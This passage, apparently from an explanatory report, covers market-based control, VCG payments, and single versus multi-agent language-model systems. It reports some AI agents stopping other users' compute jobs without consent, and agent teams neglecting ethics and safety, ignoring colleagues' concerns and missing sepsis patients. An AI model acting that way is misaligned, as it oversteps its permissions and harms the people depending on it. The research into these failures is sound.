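| Method | Information each office uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent controllers | Its own temperature and target | Worst score |
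| Huberman and Clearwater's auction | Data from all the offices, and a price | At least 10 times better than independent controllers |
| The same agents without an auction | Data from all the offices | About 10 times better than the auction, but can leave cooling unused |
| Controllers with building-wide data | Its own data and the building's averages | About 10 times better than the auction |
| Local-data market | Its own data and a price | Same as controllers with building-wide data |

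Ygge and Akkermans summarise the result as "local information + market communication = global control". It assumes that agents treat the price as something they can't influence. The exact match also requires that no office's cooling is at its upper or lower limit and that all the offices respond to cooling in the same way. A further proof that the market is the best possible assumes that cooling can move freely between any two offices. This isn't quite true of the simulated building, where the air passes along a pipe from one office to the next. The proof also takes the average temperature as given and ignores the option of cooling the building before the hottest hours.

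The market still has a central auctioneer, which receives a formula from every office and sends back a price, much as the other system receives temperatures and sends back an average. In the three-office example, the price of 2 is twice the average temperature gap of 1. The auctioneer can also read each office's gap from its formula, so the market provides no extra privacy.

The designer chose the agents' goals so that their trades would even out the temperatures, so the agents do not represent people with different interests either. Ygge and Akkermans saw practical advantages in such markets, such as being able to add a new kind of device without changing the others. But they warned against promoting agents for problems that established methods already solve, especially when the argument for agents is that information is scattered.

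### When the traders have interests of their own

Ygge and Akkermans suggested that occupants of a real building should pay for the energy they use, which would discourage them from exaggerating their needs. But paying the market price can still give them a reason to understate their needs. Suppose the occupant of office A wants 3 extra units and gets 2 at $2 each. The occupant pays $4 and values the discomfort of being 1 unit short at $1, for a total burden of $5. If the occupant's agent claims to want only 2.25 units, the price falls to $1.50 and the office gets 1.5 units. The discomfort rises to $2.25, but the payment falls to $2.25, so the total burden falls to $4.50.

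The agent gains because its demand affects the price. In a market with many traders, it usually has much less influence, so it is more reasonable to assume that agents ignore their own effect on prices.

With only a few participants, a designer needs other rules. The revelation principle, the argument about Myerson's mediator, makes them easier to find because the designer can ignore complicated forms of bargaining and consider only rules under which people are asked for the truth and have no reason to lie. The principle doesn't identify the right rules, but economists have a general method for finding them in one large class of problems.

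### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

The recipe takes its name from William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, and is usually called VCG. The controller asks everyone for their costs and picks the option with the lowest total. Each person then pays for the extra cost that their presence imposes on the others:

payment = the others' cost under the chosen option − the lowest cost the others could have had without this person.

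In the meeting example, suppose each point of inconvenience is worth $1. If everyone is honest, the controller picks slot 3. The payments depend on the combined costs of each pair.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cleo (without Ana) | 14 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana and Cleo (without Ben) | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Ana and Ben (without Cleo) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

If any one person were absent, the remaining pair could do no better than slot 3. Nobody's presence makes the others worse off, so nobody pays.

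Suppose Ana's agent tells the lie from the previous section, which moves the meeting to slot 1. Ben and Cleo's combined cost is $14, but it would have been $3 without Ana, so she pays $11. The lie saves her $2 of inconvenience but leaves her $9 worse off overall.

If the same report were true, Ana would be glad to pay, because slot 3 would cost her $12 and slot 1 would cost her only the $11 payment. The rule doesn't need to detect lies, because it charges the same amount for the same report and only a person with a real need finds the charge worth paying.

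To see why honesty is always best, let *C*(*k*) be Ana's true cost for slot *k* and *R*(*k*) the total cost that the others report. Her cost and payment together are

*C*(*k*) + *R*(*k*) − min over *j* of *R*(*j*).

Ana can't change the last term, because it depends only on what the others report. She therefore wants the controller to choose the slot with the lowest *C*(*k*) + *R*(*k*), and it does so if she reports *C* honestly, even if the others lie.

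The guarantee covers only one person acting alone. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, has the same costs as Ana. With honest reports, the meeting stays in slot 3 at a total cost of 7. If Ana's and Dan's agents both claim costs of 0, 12, 12 and 12 for the four slots, the totals become 14, 29, 27 and 27, and slot 1 wins. Neither of them pays anything, because slot 1 would still have won if only one of them had been present. Each saves $2, and the true total rises to 14.

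The method also assumes that people can measure inconvenience in money and are willing to pay that amount. The payments have to go to someone outside the group, or at least not directly to Ben and Cleo, because receiving them would give Ben and Cleo a reason to change their own reports. The controller sees everyone's costs unless it uses secure computation to hide them.

### How the limits return

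VCG solves the honesty problem if the controller can collect complete reports and find the best option. That is easy with four slots but may be impossible with many items whose values depend on one another.

Suppose a government is selling 30 radio licences to two telephone companies. A licence for one region may be worth more together with the licence for the region next to it, so a company can't just name 30 separate values. To report its values fully, it needs one for every bundle of licences, or 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 values. A computer can send a billion numbers, but the company first has to work out what each bundle is worth. With 60 licences there are more than 10¹⁸ bundles.

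Nisan and Ronen (2007) point out in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that the controller may also be unable to compute the best allocation. If it takes a shortcut, an agent may do better by reporting false costs. Suppose a controller checks the meeting slots in the order 2, 1, 3, 4 and stops as soon as the next slot is worse than the present one. With honest reports, the total cost is 10 for slot 2 and 14 for slot 1, so the controller stops at slot 2, which costs Ana 5. It uses the same shortcut to work out her payment, which is 0. If her agent falsely reports a cost of 12 for slot 2, the first three totals become 17, 14 and 5, so the controller goes on to slot 3. Ana's cost falls to 2, and the formula gives her a refund of 2.

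This lie happens to help the group because it corrects the controller's mistake. But Ana's agent now has a reason to study the shortcut and look for profitable lies, and VCG was supposed to remove that reason.

An auction that always finds the best allocation cannot always avoid the long reports, even if it runs in several rounds and bidders report only on bundles that still have a chance of winning. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, for two bidders and *L* items, any procedure that always finds the best allocation must in the worst case communicate at least 2ᴸ − 1 numbers, as many as one bidder's full report. This holds even if both bidders are honest.

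An example with two items, *x* and *y*, shows the idea behind the proof. The second bidder's values mirror the first's, so every allocation has the same total value.

| | *x* alone | *y* alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bidder's value | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second bidder's value | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Giving *x* to the first bidder and *y* to the second is worth 2 + 4 = 6. The opposite split is worth 3 + 3 = 6, and giving both items to either bidder is also worth 6. If the first bidder's value for *x* were 2.1 instead of 2, the first split would be the only best one. A procedure must therefore obtain this value to guarantee a best allocation. The same is true of every other number in the first bidder's report, which contains about a billion numbers when there are 30 items.

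Accepting a worse result doesn't always reduce communication to a practical amount. With two bidders, a seller can guarantee at least half the highest possible value by selling all the items as one bundle to the bidder who values it more. To guarantee any larger share, a procedure must in the worst case communicate at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half the items. For 30 items that is about 155 million bits, or 19 megabytes, which a computer can send in seconds. For 60 items it is about 15 million gigabytes.

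Nisan and Segal also proved that any procedure that finds the best allocation must reveal supporting prices, at which each bidder would choose what the allocation gives them. In a later survey, Segal describes this as a formal version of Hayek's insight. But the result limits Hayek's argument that prices are short messages. One price for tin is enough when buyers can decide about tin more or less separately. When the value of each item depends on the others, the seller may need a separate price for every bundle, which makes the list of prices as long as the report it was meant to replace.

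As with computation, some kinds of problem are much easier:

- **Substitutes.** If a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another, one price per item is enough, and the communication needed grows only polynomially.
- **Diminishing value.** If an extra item is never worth more to a bidder who already has more items, finding the best allocation can still take exponential communication. But a seller can guarantee half the best value by offering the items one at a time to the bidder who gains most from each. With two bidders and 30 items, this takes only 60 numbers.
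- **Identical items.** Bidders care only about how many they get. An exact answer takes at least as many numbers as there are items, but the communication for an answer within a fixed margin grows only with the logarithm of that number.

### When the agents run the calculation

The usual form of VCG also needs a trusted centre to do all the calculations. Joan Feigenbaum, Christos Papadimitriou and Scott Shenker began to study how the participants' own computers could do this work, an approach known as distributed mechanism design. Internet routing is a natural application because independent networks already compute routes by exchanging messages.

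Sharing the payment calculations among the agents creates new ways to cheat. Suppose traffic can pass through network A at a cost of 3 or network B at a cost of 5. VCG chooses A and pays it 5, which is what the route would have cost without A. If A's own computers help to calculate the payment, they can report B's cost as 9 instead of 5, and A then receives 9.

Parkes and Shneidman (2004) write in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that the early research concentrated on efficient algorithms and paid less attention to whether agents would choose to follow them. They call a distributed system faithful if no agent can gain by departing from its assigned program while the others follow theirs, even if it knows the others' private information.

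The meeting example shows why this is difficult. To charge Ana $11 for her lie, someone has to calculate that Ben and Cleo's combined cost could have been 3 without her. If Ana's agent does that calculation, it can report that it found nothing better than slot 1, where their cost is 14. Her payment is then 14 − 14 = 0, and the lie becomes profitable again.

Parkes and Shneidman propose three ways to prevent this. The designer can divide the work so that no agent does a calculation it would gain by getting wrong. Ben's and Cleo's agents would then look for the best slot without Ana, since her payment doesn't affect them. The designer can also limit agents to answering questions about their own preferences, such as whether Ana prefers slot 2 to slot 3, and leave the rest of the calculation to the centre. Or several agents can do the same calculation, with a penalty if their answers differ.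 This last method uses extra computing time, which offsets some of the benefit of sharing the work.

A simpler rule, the Groves payment, removes the problem altogether. Each person pays the full cost that the chosen option imposes on the others, without the deduction in the VCG formula. In slot 3, Ana pays $3 and bears a cost of 2 herself, Ben also pays $3 and bears 2, and Cleo pays $4 and bears 1. Each has a total burden of 5, which is the group's total cost. The three agents are still self-interested, but they now have the same goal of minimizing that total, so they can share the calculation as collaborative agents would.

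But Ana, Ben and Cleo would have to pay $10 between them to arrange a meeting that causes $5 of inconvenience, and they would probably refuse. When an agreement brings benefits instead of costs, the same rule requires the centre to pay the participants, which can leave the centre with a large deficit. The deduction in VCG makes the payments more reasonable, but it also gives agents a reason to corrupt part of the calculation.

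Even a faithful system usually needs a centre. In Parkes and Shneidman's main model, the agents do much of the computing, but a centre with a secure connection to each agent makes the final choice and enforces it. The model also assumes that agents will follow their programs when they would gain nothing by deviating. Ben's agent, for instance, must be willing to help calculate Ana's payment for no reward. Sharing out the computing can reduce the centre's workload, but by the revelation principle it can't achieve anything that a central mechanism couldn't.

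*BB-M-DPOP* combines these ideas with DPOP, the distributed version of variable elimination that the privacy researchers tested. It introduces M-DPOP, the first distributed optimisation method that implements VCG faithfully. The agents find the best joint decision without a central solver, and none can gain by misreporting its preferences or tampering with the calculation. Like DPOP, M-DPOP works best on loosely coupled problems.

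## One language-model agent or several working on the same task

A developer who splits one research question or programming job among several language-model agents doesn't need payment rules, because the agents all work for the same principal. The limits on computation and communication still apply, in a slightly different form.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is all the text it can take into account at once, such as its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own earlier reasoning. The context has a maximum length. Even within that limit, models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text, and they become less reliable as the text gets longer. Computation is limited by the token budget, which is how much text the model may generate. Agents communicate by sending each other text, often an incomplete summary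 of what they have found.

A single agent keeps everything in one context. A team can give each agent less to read, but it uses some of its computation on messages between agents.

### What a message can contain

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela compare the two arrangements in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team writes from the same material. The messages can reflect the answer only through *C*, so a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

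*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Here *I* measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely cities. The documents together rule out three of them, which provides 2 bits of information. One agent reads the documents and sends a summary that rules out only two cities, which provides 1 bit. The agent that receives the summary has to guess between the remaining two and is right half the time, while an agent with all the documents can always be right.

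By the simulation argument, the lowest possible error rate of an agent that has *C* is also no higher than the team's.

Tran and Kiela conclude that one agent should do at least as well as several, provided that it makes full use of its context and both setups have the same token budget.

If the first condition fails, a team can outperform a single agent. Suppose the single agent overlooks most of a long context and rules out only one city. It is then right a third of the time, less often than the agent that had only the summary. The theorem compares the messages with the whole context, including the parts the model overlooks.

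The second condition matters because a model can improve its answer by computing for longer, even without new information. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) points out that a discussion among agents is one way to use extra computation. The theorem describes the best possible reader, so experiments are needed to show whether a real model does better by discussing a question or by thinking alone for the same number of tokens.

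### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue. These questions require several facts in succession, such as who designed a certain company's headquarters and then where that architect was born. From MuSiQue they used only questions with four steps.

The single agent had the same reasoning budget as each of the five kinds of team, whose agents had to share it. In the sequential team, the most similar to a single agent, a planner split the question into steps, agents worked on them one after another, and a last agent wrote the answer. The other four kinds of team debated, took different roles, solved parts of the question in parallel, or chose among independent answers.

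The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

With 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, a single agent had the highest average, though its lead over the best kind of team was tiny at the largest budgets. In some cases a team did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, agents that debated answered 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 41.9% for a single agent and 45.5% for a single agent instructed to analyse the question first.

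The models often used far fewer tokens than their budgets allowed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the single agent used fewer than 300 on average and the sequential team more than 480. Of 1,175 questions, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed. But it also strayed from the question more often, and in 23 cases it found the right answer and then left it out of its final reply.

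To test the condition about context, the researchers damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, and kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the tokens, so a team seems to help most when the text is misleading. Random damage is a crude imitation of what happens in a long context. The point at which a team catches up also probably depends on the model, so a team may help less often with a newer model that uses its context better.

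### More agents or more computation

Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten calls to a model. Comparing them with a single answer from one agent gives the debate ten times as many chances to get the question right. It is fairer to compare the debate with a majority vote over several independent answers from the same model. Voting involves no communication between agents, so any gain from debate beyond the vote has to come from the discussion.

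In one set of experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the answers the five agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate improved on a single answer by 4.5 points, but discussion was associated with a loss of about 3 points compared with the vote. The vote also took less computation because it didn't require any discussion.

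The audit covered nine studies. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a vote or similar baseline. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared against that baseline. Many of those 53 advantages over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched resource, teams were on average 4.2 points less accurate.

The nine studies are not a representative sample, since six of them are sceptical audits. They also include Tran and Kiela's experiments, so the average does not independently confirm those results. The audit is better evidence of how much the choice of baseline matters than of how often teams fail.

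Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, debate scored 56.7% and voting an estimated 58.1%, which is well within the margin of error. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with only 2.4% for five agents answering independently. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the agents have discussed it first.

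Communication can help more when the agents know different things. In a second test, five agents had to choose among four candidates, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. All five saw the same four facts, which pointed to the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other facts, which pointed to the right one.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote among agents that each see part of the evidence | 1.0% |
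| Debate among agents that each see part of the evidence | 18.2% |
| The same debate, with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% |
| One agent that sees all the evidence | 92.5% |

The debate did much better than the vote while using about as many tokens. But irrelevant messages worked at least as well as real ones, perhaps because they made the agents less sure of the wrong candidate. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. The single agent with all the evidence used 777 tokens, while the debate used about 23,600. This experiment therefore suggests that giving one agent all the evidence is better when possible, although agents using a stronger model might share their facts more reliably.

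*PACE* identifies two other conditions under which communication could help. One is an outside check, such as running a program to see if it works, which can reject bad changes and keep good ones. The other is that the agents run on different models, so they may make different mistakes.

### Results on six kinds of task

Some jobs, unlike questions with short answers, require an agent to search, use tools and react to what it finds. Yubin Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on such jobs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5).

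Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a central agent, but the other agents can also communicate directly. The tests used six benchmarks, with one model missing from two of them, for a total of 260 configurations. All configurations had the same tools and task instructions and comparable limits on computation.

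The last two columns of the table show the change relative to one agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
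| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The finance tasks are easy to divide. One agent can read a company's official filings while a second looks for news about regulation and a third studies the company's operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent makes a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Planning researchers had earlier found the same difference between loosely and tightly coupled problems.

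Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs how much extra work came from failures of coordination. They report this as growth in errors, by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Over all six benchmarks, one agent failed 53.4% of the time, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. Checking helped, but on average it only brought the team back to the level of one agent.

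### Predicting which arrangement works best

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, one agent's success rate on the task and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the formula explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373), but it correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

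The formula can identify the better arrangement even when its predicted success rates are wrong, because the choice only requires ranking the arrangements correctly. If it predicts 60% for one agent and 50% for a team, and the true rates are 35% and 25%, both predictions are 25 points too high, but it still correctly ranks the single agent first. The 87% applies to new configurations on the same six benchmarks. The formula predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the data used to fit it.

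The formula gives a rule of thumb that a team rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room to improve and coordination takes just as much effort. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. WorkBench is a partial exception, where decentralised teams gained 5.6%. The statistical effect behind the rule is also less certain than it first appears, because there are only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark are not independent.

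If the rule holds, the table will soon be out of date. All nine models are from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model that scores above 45% alone on the finance tasks might gain little from a team. A team could still help that model on harder tasks that it fails alone. The contrast between finance and PlanCraft is more likely to last, because it comes from the tasks rather than the models.

### Groups that keep improving up to 128 agents

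In the same study, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more, and the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. One reason is that larger teams have more to read. If every agent reads every other agent's work, four agents read 12 reports per round in total, and sixteen read 240.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, designed a system called ScaleMAS to remove this burden. Its agents don't address one another. Like the specialists in Hearsay-II, they write to a shared store, but they don't read everything in it. An agent can do three things:

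1. **Publish** a short message about a finished piece of work, with references to the earlier messages it builds on.
2. **Search** the store, which returns only a fixed number of messages.
3. **Visit** a particular message to read it and follow its references.

The search ranks messages by how well they match the request and how often later messages cite them. No central agent assigns work or judges quality.

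With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, going from one agent to sixteen raised accuracy from 38.1% to 65.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 24.0% to 56.0% on a set of mathematical proofs. Adding more agents beyond sixteen improved accuracy on the proofs only a little. A third task was to find contradictions planted in software manuals. One agent found 4.1% of them, sixteen found 29.4% and 128 found 50.9%. In a harder version of this task with a stronger model, Claude-5-Sonnet, one agent found 10.6% of the contradictions and eight found 57.5%.

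A larger group also uses more tokens, so these gains alone do not show that communication helped. Qi and colleagues therefore compared groups of four agents that could read the shared store, could read only their own messages in it, or had no store.

| Task | Shared store | Own messages only | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Mathematical proofs | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
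| Software repairs | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Planted contradictions | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, about half of the improvement came from reading other agents' messages and half from having a place to keep notes, which a single agent could also have. The agents also divided the work without being told to. With eight agents, 24% of correct answers relied on a key document that the answering agent had never opened.

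This is consistent with the data processing argument, because the material was too large for one agent to read well and the group had a larger total budget. The comparisons at equal computation were between different kinds of groups, so they don't show what one agent could do with as many tokens as sixteen agents.

ScaleMAS also tolerated failures well. A group with one broken agent did about as well as its working members would have done without it. In a system with a central coordinator, though, the score fell by more than half when each agent, including the coordinator, missed one step in five.

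### How much freedom to delegate

Developers can give a system partial central control. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested fifteen settings with the same five agents, all running on Qwen3-Next-80B. At one end, a controller plans the work, chooses who does it and reviews the results. At the other, whichever agent has the task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on. In the thirteen settings in between, a coordinator first divides the task into pieces and sends each piece to one of these two systems with a set probability.

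| Questions | Central control | Decentralised control | Best setting in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
| SMFR (a further reasoning set) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% |

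An intermediate setting was best in five of the six cases, but Peng and colleagues caution that mixing the two kinds of control may not be the cause. The best setting for MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH sent every piece of the question to the decentralised system, and the best setting for SMFR sent almost every piece to the central controller. Dividing the question into pieces first, which neither extreme did, may explain much of the gain. The best of thirteen settings is also more likely than either extreme to owe its score to luck, which matters for a gap as small as the one between 84.1% and 85.6%.

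Agents with smaller pieces of the task produced more consistent results from one run to the next. An agent with a large piece has more decisions to make, so small differences early on can lead to very different answers.

### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also reach its target less ethically than a single agent would. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were requests for consulting advice, based on cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, agents had to write software that recommends news articles or decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

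With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, a language model graded the proposals against principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale, partly because they refused more often. Among proposals that did what the client had asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

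Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The gap was not the same for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5 it almost disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed just as large on the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent one. (GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.)

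Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether newer models had solved the problem, using five Claude models and teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In their sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445, so the agents had to give up one of the goals.

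| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent | Safety of news recommendations, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how a team will behave.

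Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, and fix it when they did notice. Averaged across models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points. The link was weaker on the news task.

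### Which remedies worked

Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable.

Two changes worked better. The project manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The manager also wrote the whole team a document setting out the safety requirements. The safety lead restored the habits of testing and fixing, while the document seems to have made each programmer more cautious. With all five models, the two changes together brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, the teams came within a few points of a single agent, except with Opus 4.6, where the team remained 8 points behind.

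In the consulting tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same role to an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team. Teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent when both used Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on these tasks.

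## One AI agent for each person or one for the whole group

The teams in the previous section had one principal, which could settle any disagreement by changing the instructions. Groups of people often have no one with that authority. Colleagues who share a computing budget, or friends who order dinner together, can each use their own agent or all share one. Paliskara and colleagues compared the two options in 77 simulated scenarios, in which users make competing requests for something they share but have room to compromise.

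The study tested three arrangements. A coordinator receives every user's request and acts for everyone. In a team that can talk, each user has an agent, and the agents can message one another. A silent team is the same, except that its agents can't message one another.

| Environment | What the users share | Scenarios | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Tokens for 4–16 researchers' overnight jobs | 25 | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best plan |
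| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 24 | The urgent patient gets a slot in time, and the patient who lost it gets a new one |
| Personal assistants | A food order, restaurant table or trip for 4–16 people | 25 | The group's order or booking respects one user's particular request |
| Software release | One or two machines that test four programmers' changes | 3 | Value of the changes released, compared with the best plan |

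The researchers used two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max. Only the Claude models have results in all four environments.

| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team that can talk | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
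| Clinic, facts scattered over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

Teams whose agents couldn't message each other reached only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best plan for the computing budget. In the clinic, though, for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, these teams did at least as well as teams that could exchange messages. Clinic agents can read one another's notes on patients' records, so they can share information without messages.

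### A budget that nobody manages

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have set up 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs will provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday, and Viktor's are for a scientific paper. Omar's are routine checks, and Rosa writes that hers can wait until Friday.

All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speed they use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after about five hours. Ninety of the 92 jobs need fifteen hours each, so none of them finishes unless someone steps in. Stopping Omar's and Rosa's jobs and half of Viktor's would cut the total to 99 million tokens, and all the other jobs could finish.

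Any agent can stop any job, but an agent that looks after only its own user's work has little reason to do so, and each can wait for another to act. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. In a statistical analysis, the lower scores of larger teams were most clearly associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

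GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because an agent had cut some jobs. A coordinator makes the same kind of cut, but all the users have asked it to manage their work.

### Urgent patients who did not get a slot

One clinic patient, Dennis Ashfold, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the version where the facts are scattered, he calls only to postpone next week's test. Later his daughter calls about her inhaler, reaches a different agent, and mentions his antibiotic in passing. Neither call alone shows that his case is urgent, but a coordinator hears both.

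Scattering the facts made a large difference for some models. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team was 4 points behind the coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call (92.8% vs. 96.8%), but 36 points behind when the facts were scattered (56.9% vs. 92.6%).

Missing information explains only some of the failures. When the facts about a patient were scattered and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, and the agent that last dealt with the patient already had them in 57%. These agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment.

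The researchers then also told every agent in the team to insist on a same-day appointment for an urgent patient, to act on what one caller says about another patient, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate over all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams.

Both figures are higher than the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%, but the coordinators did not receive the new instructions. The experiment shows that clear instructions help a team greatly, but not whether a team would beat a coordinator given the same instructions. A coordinator can also make the mistake of offering a later day. However, the choice of scenarios may have favoured the coordinator, because during development the researchers screened the clinic scenarios for ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

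### Orders placed before the messages arrive

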